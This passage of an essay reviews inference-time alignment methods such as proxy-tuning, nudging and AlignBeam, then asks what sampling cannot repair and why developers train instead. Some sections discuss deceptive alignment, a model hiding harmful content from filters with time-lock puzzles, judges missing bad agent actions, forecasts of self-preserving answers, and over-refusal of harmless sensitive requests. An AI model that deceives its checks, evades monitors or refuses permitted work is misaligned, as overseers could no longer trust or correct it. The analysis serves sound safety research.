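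DExperts introduced this arithmetic in 2021 with two small models, one tuned on inoffensive text and the other on toxic text. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning later applied it to general assistants, subtracting the untuned version of the small model instead of the toxic one.

The formula treats the small models' log-ratio as a token-level reward. If the large model and the untuned small model were identical, the rule would be exact, because the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities for the rest of the text, averaged over the untuned model's completions, always equals one. V would then need no extra term for future reward. For this reason, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* finds that value functions of this kind don't suffer from errors that grow with length. When the large model differs from the untuned small one, the average is no longer one, and the rule is only approximate.

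A related design trains the small model to correct the large one. In *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues multiply the frozen large model's probabilities by those of a small "residual aligner". Rescaling this product token by token generally gives a different distribution from rescaling it once over whole answers, though they present the two as equivalent. Suppose that both models give equal probability to two first tokens, A and B, and that both give probability 1 to a single continuation after A but split evenly between two continuations after B. Rescaling over whole answers makes A twice as likely as B, while rescaling token by token leaves them equally likely.

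The approximation can still be useful. With an aligner of 1 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B won 70.2% of comparisons with human-labelled summaries, up from 65.7% and about the same as the 70.1% it reached when Liu and colleagues tuned all its weights. A larger aligner raised the score of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 59.8% to 61.9%, less than the 66.9% it reached with tuning of all its weights. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the scores are adjusted for length. The large models had first been tuned briefly on conversations to learn where an answer ends.

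### A tuned model as its own guide

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* applies the ratio to a single preference-trained model. At each step, it picks the token whose probability rose by the largest factor during preference training. The formula for the target distribution implies that a well-trained model still favours answers that were likely before this training, even when another answer has a higher reward. Dividing by the model's earlier probabilities removes this bias.

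Dividing by small probabilities is risky, because a token that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has the largest ratio and is still probably wrong. The method therefore considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the tuned model's most probable token. Among these, it maximises the learned reward, so it relies on this cutoff to avoid overoptimisation.

On everyday prompts, GPT-4-turbo preferred the method's answers to the tuned model's ordinary greedy answers 71.5% of the time for OLMo-2-7B and 75.2% for OLMo-2-13B. In a human evaluation on a smaller model, raters preferred the method's answers 58.7% of the time, but this result is less certain because the study's 502 judgements were spread over four baselines. The method improves on post-training but can't replace it. It needs two model passes per token, which roughly doubles the computation, and it gave mixed results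 with models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

### When guidance makes the base model worse

Nudging, which Fei, Razeghi and Singh proposed in 2025, uses a small aligned model only where a large base model is uncertain. The base model writes the answer until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, such as 0.4, and the aligned model then supplies the next token. This assumes that the small model chooses better tokens than the large one where the large one is uncertain.

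Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, checked that assumption on six tests, using nine models from three families, and found failures across many pairs. When a small Qwen model guided a larger Qwen base model, performance fell on all six tests. Other pairs did well. On school mathematics, guidance from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 32% to 67%, though the developers' own post-trained version of Gemma reached 86%.

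The results on truthfulness are more worrying for alignment. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, scored 58% on its own and between 45% and 51% with each of three guides. With the Qwen guide, the pair scored 48%, the same as the guide alone, so combining the models lost the larger model's advantage.

Pairs with more interventions tended to do worse, and the relationship was statistically significant on three of the six tests. This may be because a bad suggestion leads the base model into unfamiliar text, where its uncertainty rises again and triggers more interventions. But interventions may also be frequent because the two models are a poor match. Limiting how often a guide intervenes blocks its good suggestions as well as its bad ones. When Gan and colleagues stopped all guidance once it had supplied 15% of the tokens, accuracy on mathematics fell for all four pairs they tested.

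BlendIn averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions, giving more weight to the more confident model. The largest reported improvement, 50%, is a rise from 10 to 15 correct responses out of 100. On the full tests, the gains were between zero and two percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The safety results are hard to use because the same pair of models with the same method scored 3% on a sample of 100 prompts and 52% on the full test, a difference far too large to be chance.

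### AlignBeam and the cost of steering

Mixing two models' probabilities usually requires them to share a vocabulary, which rules out most pairs from different developers. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) avoids this requirement. It takes the 50 most probable next tokens from a small aligned model, the "anchor", converts each to text, and re-encodes it in the base model's vocabulary. By default, it drops any token that doesn't map to a single token in that vocabulary.

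AlignBeam then averages the two models' probabilities for only the first few tokens, usually six. It develops three candidate openings this way and has the base model finish each one alone. A small judge model then picks the safest result. In all the main tests, both the anchor and the judge were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

With the base model Llama-3.1-8B, Chawla and colleagues measured the following refusal rates. The slowdowns are ranges over several models.

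| Method | Harmful requests, HarmBench | Harmful requests, AdvBench | Harmless but sensitive requests, OR-Bench-Hard | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 15.0% | 17.5% | 11.0% | none |
| Fixed opening | 82.0% | 97.7% | 23.7% | 2.4–3.2× |
| AlignBeam | 79.6% | 94.4% | 22.3% | 4.6–6.6× |
| Separate filter on prompts | 98.2% | 99.4% | 34.5% | 4.1–6.0× |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average time per answer rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. Finishing all three candidates took most of the extra time. A version with a single candidate and no judge took about twice as long as the base model and kept roughly 80% of the safety gain. In the same setup, proxy-tuning was 4.9 to 5.4 times slower than the base model.

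The second row of the table shows that starting every answer with the same prepared words produced slightly more refusals of harmful requests than AlignBeam, and nearly the same rate of unnecessary refusals, with about half the compute. This is consistent with the team's finding that mixing just the first three tokens produced most of the effect. If a refusal depends mainly on how the answer begins, a simple sampler can produce one.

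These rates also depend on how the team counted refusals. A response counted if it contained any of 22 phrases, including "sorry" and "illegal", which the team called a conservative measure. By that count, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 77 percentage points on AdvBench. When a classifier judged whether the responses were harmful, the improvement was 46 points, from 52.5% harmless to 98.3%. The second gain is smaller because many of the base model's responses were incoherent and therefore harmless.

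AlignBeam was much weaker against long, deceptive prompts, where it raised refusals from 13.3% to 19.7%. A mathematics model refused in its first six tokens and then answered the harmful request, so the team had to mix 20 tokens. The reported drop in accuracy on mathematics and medical questions was only 0.4 points, but it was measured with the single-candidate version and a more permissive prompt, not the settings that produced the refusals in the table.

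### Is this still alignment by sampling?

Each of these methods relies on a second model that has already been aligned by training. Nudging and AlignBeam use models that have been through full post-training, and proxy-tuning subtracts one model from another to isolate what that training added. The methods meet the usual definition of inference-time alignment because the base model's weights never change. But a reader could fairly object that sampling hasn't replaced post-training here, only moved it to a smaller model.

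The same objection applies to best-of-n, since a reward model also learns from human preferences, but less forcefully, because a reward model only scores text while a guide also helps generate it. AlignBeam's results show how much the guide affects the output. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replaced the Qwen anchor, the classifier rated 99.6% of the responses on AdvBench harmless, but the share containing one of the 22 refusal phrases fell from 94.4% to 7.1%. The base model was the same in both runs and had taken on the new anchor's way of declining.

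AlignBeam kept some of its effect without an aligned anchor. With the untuned version of the Qwen model as the anchor, it refused 69.4% of AdvBench prompts, which the team credits to the search over candidate openings. But that search normally ends with the instruction-tuned judge, so this is not a clean test of a system without an aligned model.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that safety alignment is not an intrinsic property of a model's weights, and that one model can supply it to another. This is reasonable as a claim about outputs, and it means a developer could maintain one small aligned model, called an anchor, to guide many large models instead of retraining each of them. However, running the anchor adds computation to every answer, and its faults carry over to the combined system. A Qwen base model paired with an anchor of half a billion weights refused 63% of harmless but sensitive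 requests, compared with 41% when the anchor had 7 billion.

DExperts is the closest of these methods to steering without reward-based training. Its two small models were trained on log-likelihood, like the base model, and differed only in the text that people had chosen for them. Combining the three models during sampling made the output less toxic, and the only information about values came from the labels used to sort the text.

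## What can sampling not repair?

Some problems would remain even if the reward model were good and the sampler reached its target. A few arise because sampling doesn't change the model's weights, but others affect post-trained models just as much.

### Harms too rare to show up in tests

Suppose a filter on the fever answers rejects 99.9% of those that recommend the dangerous dose and none of the others. The base model recommends the dangerous dose 30% of the time, so about 0.04% of the answers that pass the filter recommend it. A tester who reads a hundred of them will probably find nothing wrong, but if a million parents ask the question, about 430 will get the dangerous dose.

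If none of N random outputs is harmful, a developer can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful outputs is below about 3/N. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one output in a million is harmful, the developer would need about three million random outputs, and a person or an automated system would have to judge every one harmless.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such rates with fewer samples. They gave random strings of tokens to very small models, with one to four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. These rates are therefore over random inputs, not repeated draws from one prompt. They used more than four billion inputs to measure the true rates and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.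 They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If an input that produces the rare output is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each draw of it counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. One version multiplies each input's probability by an exponential of the model's score for the rare token. This is the formula for the target distribution Q\*, applied to prompts instead of answers.

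Another method splits the model's internal activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, treating the parts as independent. This turns 65,536 observations into about four billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling, and it doesn't need to find an input that produces the rare output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no such input for the rarest tokens, so its estimate is zero. The method that recombines activations tends to overestimate rare events instead. Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, if there are six thresholds and a tenth of the remaining cases pass each one, the final event has a rate of one in a million. When overestimates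 and underestimates counted equally, their method beat the strongest earlier method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

All this work concerns single tokens, and Wu and Hilton concede that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic requests to Anthropic's Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request, they measured the probability that a sampled output would show unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Even requests that a model nearly always refuses can have a small positive probability of producing such behaviour.

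They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests. Let p(n) be the level that one request in n exceeds. They assume that −log p(n) falls as a power of n, and fit the curve to the ten riskiest requests in a test. If one request in 100 has a probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 above 1%, then −log p(n) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Each further tenfold increase in n reduces it by another third, so the forecast is 4.6% for one request in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

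When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also forecast how likely a model would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst of many operator instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but it was 14 points where a developer most needs a forecast, on the questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

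A tenfold error is large for a release decision, though an ordinary test would often have shown no risk. Most of the misuse forecasts also measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, not of every harmful answer. The method assumes that requests after release will resemble those in the test, but people who want harmful answers change their requests when the first ones fail.

Post-training has the same problem with rare harms, since it lowers their probability without reducing it to zero. A filter can reduce this to zero for any harm it always recognises. For other harms, post-training and filtering work well together. If post-training cut the model's rate of dangerous doses from 30% to 1%, the same filter would let about ten through per million answers instead of 430. Selection methods with a 1/q bound are less useful, because they limit how much more common a rare harm can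 become but don't make it rarer.

### Harms the judge can't recognise

If a reward model gives a harmful answer and a harmless one the same score, their relative odds stay the same as in the base model, however many samples the developer draws.

A better judge would help, but there may be harms that no practical judge could detect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption. For any language model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter sees both the prompt and the answer and uses more computing time than the model.

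The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which take little work to create but a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The second model encodes a puzzle in word choices that look random, and the measure of harm depends on the solution. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the output from ordinary text.

The theorem shows that some models defeat every efficient filter, but it doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use. Both the model and the measure of harm are artificial, and Ball and colleagues grant that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Any doctor could spot the dangerous dose, for example. Their more realistic example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A judge could easily miss that, though the theorem doesn't establish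 how often this would happen.

The proof also assumes that the model can control its own random choices. When a developer samples from a base model, the developer's program makes those choices and the model supplies only the probabilities. To hide a message, the model would then probably have to make particular words nearly certain, which a developer who could see the probabilities might notice. So the result is more worrying for someone who receives finished text from an untrusted system than for someone who runs the sampler.

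Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model's weights can make it safe, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, but they also have a good practical argument. If a judge has to be as capable as the model it checks, a developer could use the judge for the original task and drop the untrusted model. They make this argument against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use AI systems without goals as guardrails for more agentic ones.

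The best reply is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A mathematician can verify a proof that they couldn't have found, and a judge that returns only a score has fewer ways to cause harm than a system that writes plans. This reply is weaker for advice whose effects take years to appear.

Post-training also depends on judges. A reward model that can't recognise a harm provides no training signal against it. Training might still generalise from the harms people do recognise, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiment. But a reward model used for sampling can also generalise, and the developer can give it extra time to examine the answer a user is about to see.

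### Actions that can't be redrawn

In the cases discussed so far, rejecting a draft wastes only the computation used on it. But some models also send emails, move money or delete files, and a sampler can't take back a sent email and draw another. It has to choose an action before the model carries it out, using a judge's estimate of the consequences.

Mistakes also add up over a long task. If each of 1,000 steps offers one bad action and the judge misses 0.1% of them, the judge catches all 1,000 with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so at least one gets through about 63% of the time. To keep that chance below 1%, the judge can miss at most about one bad action in 100,000.

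This calculation assumes the judge's misses are independent. A second judge whose errors were unrelated to the first's would reduce the chance of a bad action getting through from 63% to 0.1%. If the second judge missed half of the actions the first one missed, the chance would still be 39%. Judges trained on similar data are likely to miss some of the same actions, so adding more of them may help much less than the 0.1% figure suggests.

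The same arithmetic applies to a post-trained agent, but the agent may propose fewer bad actions. If it proposes a bad action at only one step in the task, the original judge lets that action through 0.1% of the time. For long tasks, this is a strong reason to improve the model as well as the sampler.

Selection can still help a lot. Before acting, a sampler can draw several complete plans and discard those with an unacceptable step. During the task, it can draw several candidate actions and carry out one of them. It can't choose how the world responds, so it picks the action with the best expected result. It can also try actions first in a simulation or on copies of the files they would change.

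The chance of lasting harm depends heavily on how many actions are irreversible. If only ten of the 1,000 steps could cause such harm, and someone notices and undoes mistakes in the rest, the chance falls from 63% to about 1%. A person might then have time to approve those ten steps, but few people would carefully check all 1,000.

A plan that looked safe in advance may become unsafe if an action has an unexpected result. Judging one step at a time can miss harm that comes from several steps together, such as a series of small payments that empties an account. Ball and colleagues suggest that in some situations nobody can judge how harmful an action is without carrying it out. If so, selecting actions beforehand won't help in those situations. Methods for estimating rare harms don't help much yet either, because Wu and Hilton leave long chains of text and interaction with the outside world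 to future work.

### What the weights may contain

If training has given a model a goal that conflicts with people's interests, a sampler may filter out the outputs that serve that goal, but the goal remains in the weights. A model could also behave well only when its input looks like a test, which is known as deceptive alignment. A judge that checks every output after the model is released offers some protection, since it doesn't rely on the earlier tests, but the model may make harmful outputs hard for the judge to recognise.

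A base model could also produce dangerous text without having any goal. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a model continuing an exceptionally good research paper has to infer who might have written it. A very strong chess game was probably played by human masters in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Similarly, a strong predictor might infer that a sufficiently impressive paper was written by an AI, perhaps a misaligned one trying to manipulate its readers.

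Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to there being a misaligned AI that could make any given text appear. Seeing a text raises the probability that such an AI is responsible to only 1% if people would otherwise have written it with probability one in ten, but to 99% if that probability was one in 100,000. Selecting the highest-scoring of very many drafts could have a similar effect, because a very high score is also evidence about the author.

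This matters even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. If a human researcher tried to write what a hostile superintelligence would write, the researcher would be a poor source of advice, even though the imitation would be imperfect.

There is little direct evidence for this concern. In one example from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about the future of AI and then attributed it to "an AI writer". This shows that a model can attribute its own text to an AI, but it doesn't show that the model predicts the AI to be misaligned, and post-training may have influenced the attribution. The concern doesn't apply to the parent's question, since sound advice about a fever is well within human ability.

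The paper considers several remedies:

- The prompt can describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This can't reduce the probability of an AI author below the probability that a deceptive AI already exists, because such an AI could fake the evidence.
- Developers can train only on older text, or remove text written by AI. Older text leaves out recent knowledge, and even a little AI text that escaped the filter would teach the model that AI authors are possible.
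- They can split a project into many short tasks, each of which people could plausibly complete. If each task independently has a probability p of leading the model to imitate a misaligned AI, this will happen about once in every 1/p tasks.
- They can ask for less, requesting only work that the model can actually do and that people could plausibly have written.

The last remedy is the most convincing because it addresses the cause, but it gives up the most capability. According to the paper, careful prompting can be expected to work, at best, up to the level that some conceivable group of people could achieve. Research beyond that level requires another method.

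Another risk is that predictions can influence the events they predict. If people trade on a model's forecast that a share price will fall, they may cause the fall. A model that chose its forecasts for accuracy would favour self-fulfilling ones, whether or not the results were good for anyone. Log-likelihood training teaches a model neither to do this nor to avoid it, because the model's outputs don't affect the text it is learning to predict.

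The main reply to worries about hidden goals, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* itself makes, is that a predictor need not have any. Predicting text well requires a detailed model of the world, but once a network has that model, the aim of predicting the next token takes very little extra to specify. A network that had some other aim and predicted well only as a pretence would therefore be little simpler. Satisfying human preferences is much harder to specify, so training for it leaves more room for a simpler substitute. The log-likelihood objective also doesn't directly reward long-term results, and it gives little reward for a model's knowledge of its own situation.

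If this argument is right, keeping the base model's weights unchanged may be safer than post-training them. The paper leaves open whether reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a predictor with a built-in condition or an agent that pursues reward. Sampling avoids that question because it doesn't change the predictor.

The argument is plausible, but nobody can yet confirm it by looking inside a large model. Predicting people requires some ability to represent long-term planning, and the paper acknowledges that training might repurpose this ability, so it recommends better tools for inspecting models. The argument also does not address the concern about authors, because a predictor with no goals could still accurately predict what a misaligned AI would write.

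### Who controls the sampler

An aligned sampler protects people only while someone runs it. If a company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the sampler. Someone with bad intentions could also use the same selection methods with a reward that favours harm.

Post-training changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads a post-trained model gets its protections without adding anything. Further training on harmful advice can undo these protections, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiment. A post-trained model's safety behaviour can also depend on sampling settings. Post-training is therefore a better safeguard against carelessness than a separate sampler, but neither offers much protection against a determined person with the weights and some skill.

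A company that keeps the weights on its own computers, by contrast, can run the sampler on every request, and users can't replace it. When the company discovers a new kind of harm, it can update the judge without retraining the model, and go back to the old judge if the new one rejects too many good answers. But users depend on the company to keep the sampler running, even when demand is high and checking every answer takes a lot of computing power.

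## Is sampling neglected, and why do developers train instead?

Companies that could run a sampler on every request mostly align their models by training them instead. One possible reason is that researchers have neglected sampling. Another is that training clearly costs less for anyone with many users.

### The case for neglect

Most alignment work changes a model's weights. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider et al., 2024) calls such methods predominant, and *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar techniques the de facto cornerstone of alignment after pretraining.

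A better sampler would have some advantages over a better training method. It would work immediately on existing models, developers could revise it without retraining anything, and it would preserve the base model's range of answers. Researchers who build samplers make these points separately, usually to explain why they built one. Quamar and colleagues object that training is expensive, produces a static model and can cause mode collapse, where the model keeps giving much the same output. Faria notes that outsiders can't train models whose weights are private. One could argue from these points that the field should move much of its effort from training to sampling, but the papers don't make that claim themselves.

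The point about revision is the best of them. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* describes decoding-time realignment, which imitates models trained at different values of β without training a new one for each. The formula for the target distribution shows why this is possible. Suppose a developer has the base model and a version trained exactly to the target at β = 1. For any answer, the trained model's probability divided by the base model's is proportional to exp(r). Squaring that ratio, multiplying by the base probability and rescaling gives the target at β = 0.5. In the original fever example, this raises the probability of the excellent answer from 27% to 62%. Doing this token by token is only approximate, but it lets a developer try many settings in an afternoon.

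Range is a weaker reason to prefer sampling than it seems. With best-of-64, the parent model returns the excellent answer 96% of the time, so its users see as little variety as users of a heavily trained model. The weights keep the variety, and the developer can recover it by turning the sampler off, but a developer who trains can also recover it by keeping a copy of the old weights.

### Measuring the effort

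Judging whether sampling is neglected requires counts of the work on it, and good counts are hard to find. The *‘NN sampling’ directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, is a poor measure of the field because it contains what one reader chose to collect, including a re-examination of GPT-4's bar exam score. It lists 24 works from 2024 and only four from 2025, even though QAlign, AdaSearch and the theory of pessimistic sampling all date from 2025.

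Surveys are a somewhat better guide. In a 2024 survey, Welleck and colleagues wrote that researchers had paid less attention to extra computation during generation than during training. They meant generation in general, including mathematics and code, not alignment specifically. They also noted that research on methods that treat the model as a black box is widely accessible. A student with no training budget can invent a way to choose among a model's outputs, so the subject is unlikely to stay neglected for long.

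Sampling is no longer neglected. By August 2025, there was enough work to fill *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), whose references include decoding methods for black-box models and for several objectives at once. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) groups earlier methods into families, such as beam search with rewards, tree search and best-of-n, and proposes its own method. AlignBeam and several faster forms of power sampling followed in 2026.

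This growth refutes the claim that hardly anyone works on sampling, but sampling could still be getting too small a share of research. Research on training grew as well, and nobody has published the two totals side by side. Even with the totals, one would need some idea of the right share to judge whether sampling gets too little.

### Is the target more neglected than the sampler?

In the comments on his post with Perez and Buckley, Korbak took nearly the opposite view. He thought choosing the target was more neglected than sampling and often specific to alignment, while sampling was a generic problem that people would make progress on anyway.

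Events since then mostly support the second half of this. Karan and Du developed power sampling to improve reasoning, without any particular interest in values, and presented it in a talk at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. An online essay, *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, lists controlled decoding and combining search with language models among the topics that advance both capabilities and alignment. It also explains that capabilities research is hard to slow because better benchmark scores make for publishable papers, useful systems earn money, and companies compete. Those incentives apply to any sampler that makes a model better at mathematics.

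Chalkidis provides evidence for the first half from public documents on six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The algorithms that learn from preference data have received considerable attention, but the choice of objectives and data remains obscure. All the developers aim at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely explain what should happen when these aims conflict, or who chose them.

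The formula for a target distribution takes a single reward for each output, so that reward has to combine helpfulness with avoiding harm. When a tired parent asks about a dose of medicine, a terse reply with the right dose may be the most helpful, while a reply that sends every parent to a doctor may be the least likely to do harm. Someone has to decide how much reward each reply gets. A perfect sampler would follow those rewards exactly, even if nobody had thought carefully about the tradeoff.

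Korbak's argument is weaker for the parts of sampling that matter mainly to alignment. People who want higher scores in mathematics have little reason to care about a failure that occurs once in a million answers, or about a reward model that overrates flattery. Progress on general samplers may therefore leave those problems unsolved. The complaint that sampling is neglected is more defensible for these parts than for sampling as a whole.

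### What best-of-16 costs

Companies have to pay for the computation they run, which gives them a reason to fine-tune. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that fine-tuning does the computation for inference during training rather than for every input.

Let g be the cost of generating one answer, s the cost of scoring it, and T the one-time cost of training. Over m queries, best-of-n costs m × n × (g + s), while a trained model that answers with a single draw costs T + m × g. Setting the two equal gives the break-even number of queries:

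m = T / [(n − 1)g + ns]

The denominator is what best-of-n adds to the cost of each query. The formula leaves out the cost of building the reward model, since both approaches need one, and assumes that both produce equally good answers.

Suppose scoring an answer costs a tenth as much as generating it, and training costs as much as generating 100 million answers. (Both figures are made up, and real ones vary a great deal.)

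| n | Extra cost per query | Break-even number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2g | 83 million |
| 4 | 3.4g | 29 million |
| 16 | 16.6g | 6.0 million |
| 64 | 69.4g | 1.4 million |

A service that answers a million questions a day would reach the break-even point for best-of-16 in six days. After that, sampling would use about 17 times as much extra computation each day as necessary, for as long as the model stays in use.

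Training can also take much less computation than this. A developer could run best-of-16 on 100,000 prompts and train the model on the winning answers. Generating and scoring the candidates takes 17.6g per prompt. If training on each winner takes another 3g, the total is about 2.1 million g, which the service recovers after 124,000 queries, or three hours. This total leaves out staff, failed runs and testing, which may well cost more than the computation.

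The formula also shows when sampling makes sense. A hospital with 10,000 questions a year would take 600 years to reach the break-even point of six million. A company that revised its reward model every day would have to retrain every day, spending T each time, so it would do better to sample if it had only a million questions a day. A company could also use best-of-16 only where mistakes matter most. If that is 1% of its traffic, the break-even point rises a hundredfold to 600 million queries, or 600 days at a million a day.

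Samplers that use less compute also help. Sun and colleagues say that best-of-n is as effective as the best post-training methods but "computationally not viable", and offer a version that stops generating unpromising answers early, which they report is 16 to 32 times more efficient. Saving that much requires many candidates, because stopping 15 of 16 candidates at the first word would reduce compute by at most a factor of 16. The method also has to judge unfinished answers, which is difficult. Even the most efficient selection takes more compute than drawing one answer, so greater efficiency only postpones the break-even point. On the same assumptions, AlignBeam's roughly fivefold slowdown would put that point at about 25 million queries.

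### Putting the sampler into the weights

Developers can both invent samplers and train models. They can use a new sampler to produce better outputs, then train the model to produce those outputs directly, which distills the sampler into the model.

The simplest case starts from a prompt. In 2021, Askell and colleagues took their 14 example conversations and trained the model so that its probabilities without the conversations approached its earlier probabilities with them. They called this context distillation. In the fever example, it would train the base model to answer as though the clinic heading were always there, so the operator would no longer have to include the heading in every request. The harmful answer would keep its 6% probability, because the trained model copies the prompted model.

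Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, did the same for best-of-n. They first worked out which reinforcement learning problem best-of-n solves. If no answers tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by

n uⁿ⁻¹ = n × exp((n − 1) log u)

The best-of-n distribution has the form of the exponential target, with β = 1/(n − 1) and log u as the reward, where u is an answer's percentile. So ideal penalised training with this reward and β = 1/15 would produce the same distribution as best-of-16.

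Because of that logarithm, moving from the bottom 1% of answers to the median raises the reward by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top 1% raises it by only 0.7. A model trained on this reward therefore learns mainly to avoid bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the method is less prone to reward hacking than ordinary reward maximisation, both for this reason and because it does not depend on the size of the scores.

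A developer can train a model towards the best-of-n distribution in two ways. One is to collect best-of-n outputs and raise their log-likelihood, which is the pretraining objective applied to different text. The other is to sample from the model being trained and reward it for outputs that best-of-n would favour. The first tends to spread probability too widely, and the second can make the model collapse onto a few outputs. In a summarisation test with n = 8, an equal mixture of the two brought the model close to best-of-8 by both measures of divergence. Neither method achieved this alone.

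Large values of n would make the training expensive. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by noticing that the best of two draws from a best-of-2 sampler is the best of four original draws. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore amount to best-of-1,024. Their practical version blends the rounds together:

1. For each prompt, draw one answer from the model in training and two from an anchor, which is a slow-moving average of that model's weights.
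2. Train the model to imitate the better of the anchor's two answers.
3. Penalise the model's own answer if it scores below both of the anchor's.
4. Move the anchor a little towards the model, and repeat.

On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, this method achieved more reward for a given divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it for the released versions of Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. Gemma 1.1 7B beat a similar model from Mistral on safety and on following instructions, but the two models differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence for the method. *Faster WIND* (2024) speeds up this kind of repeated distillation and has the same motivation, that best-of-n takes a lot of compute to run.

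Distillation copies the sampler's faults along with its strengths. In the version of the fever example with the flattering falsehood, ten perfect rounds of distillation would produce a model that gives the falsehood 64% of the time, the same rate as best-of-1,024. Developers who repeat distillation don't have to choose n in advance, but they still have to decide when to stop.

Distillation also weakens the protection against dangerous answers. With a correct reward, best-of-16 gives the dangerous dose only if all 16 draws are dangerous, which happens about four times in a billion. A distilled model only approximates that distribution, and the reward model no longer scores the answer before the parent sees it. A developer can always add a filter to catch the extra dangerous answers, but filtering is a form of sampling.

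### Training for the sampler

If the developer plans to run a sampler, the best model to train may differ from the best one to use without a sampler. Suppose one model always gives the good fever answer, with a reward of 1. Another gives the excellent answer 40% of the time and the unhelpful one 60% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8. The first model is better with a single draw. With best-of-4, the second averages 1.74 and the first still averages 1. But if a hostile user draws four answers and keeps the worst, the second model averages 0.05.

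In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a model to do well with the sampler that will be applied to it. Their objective is the new model's win rate against the old one after both have gone through the sampler, minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that ordinary KL-penalised training on a suitably transformed reward reaches the optimum for any sampler. Finding the exact transformation is impractical for a real model, so they use an approximation.

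They first replace each raw score with a percentile u, found by comparing the answer with 100 answers to the same prompt from the original model. For best-of-4, they then use e¹⁰ᵘ as the reward, so a top answer earns about 148 times as much as a median one. This suits a model that needs only one excellent attempt in four. For a user who keeps the worst answer, they use −e⁻¹⁰ᵘ. The penalty is 1 for the worst answers and less than 0.01 for a median one, so training focuses almost entirely on removing the worst answers.

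They tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had already learned from demonstrations. The method raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation compared with the best existing method. On harmlessness, where the worst of several answers counts, the gain was up to 5%. These gains are modest, and the judge was a larger reward model that matches human preferences only about 77% of the time. The percentile step alone gave results at least as good as rival methods, even with a single draw.

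*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) compared distilling the sampler, by training on the best of 16 samples, with training that takes best-of-n sampling into account. It tested both on competition mathematics with a Gemma model of 2 billion weights. Both improved the model's later best-of-n accuracy, but the second improved it more. So developers should change the weights either way, by distilling the sampler if they plan to draw one sample and by training for best-of-n if they plan to draw many.

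Much sampling research ends up inside training in this way. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 partly on best-of-n outputs, and Huang and colleagues report that methods in this family are widely used throughout the post-training of frontier models. Looking only for samplers in finished products would therefore underestimate how much the research has mattered. If anything, developers seem to neglect the option of using the base model without further training, and they have a good reason to, given the break-even formula.

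### What developers disclose

Developers publish much more about training than about what happens to an answer before it reaches the user. Chalkidis surveyed their documents with ten questions about objectives, annotators and preference data, none of them about sampling. The survey therefore shows that developers train on preferences, but not how often they also select or filter outputs. Filtering does have a long history, and Korbak's post describes rejecting an offensive output and drawing again as the most popular of the sampling methods, already used in several production systems.

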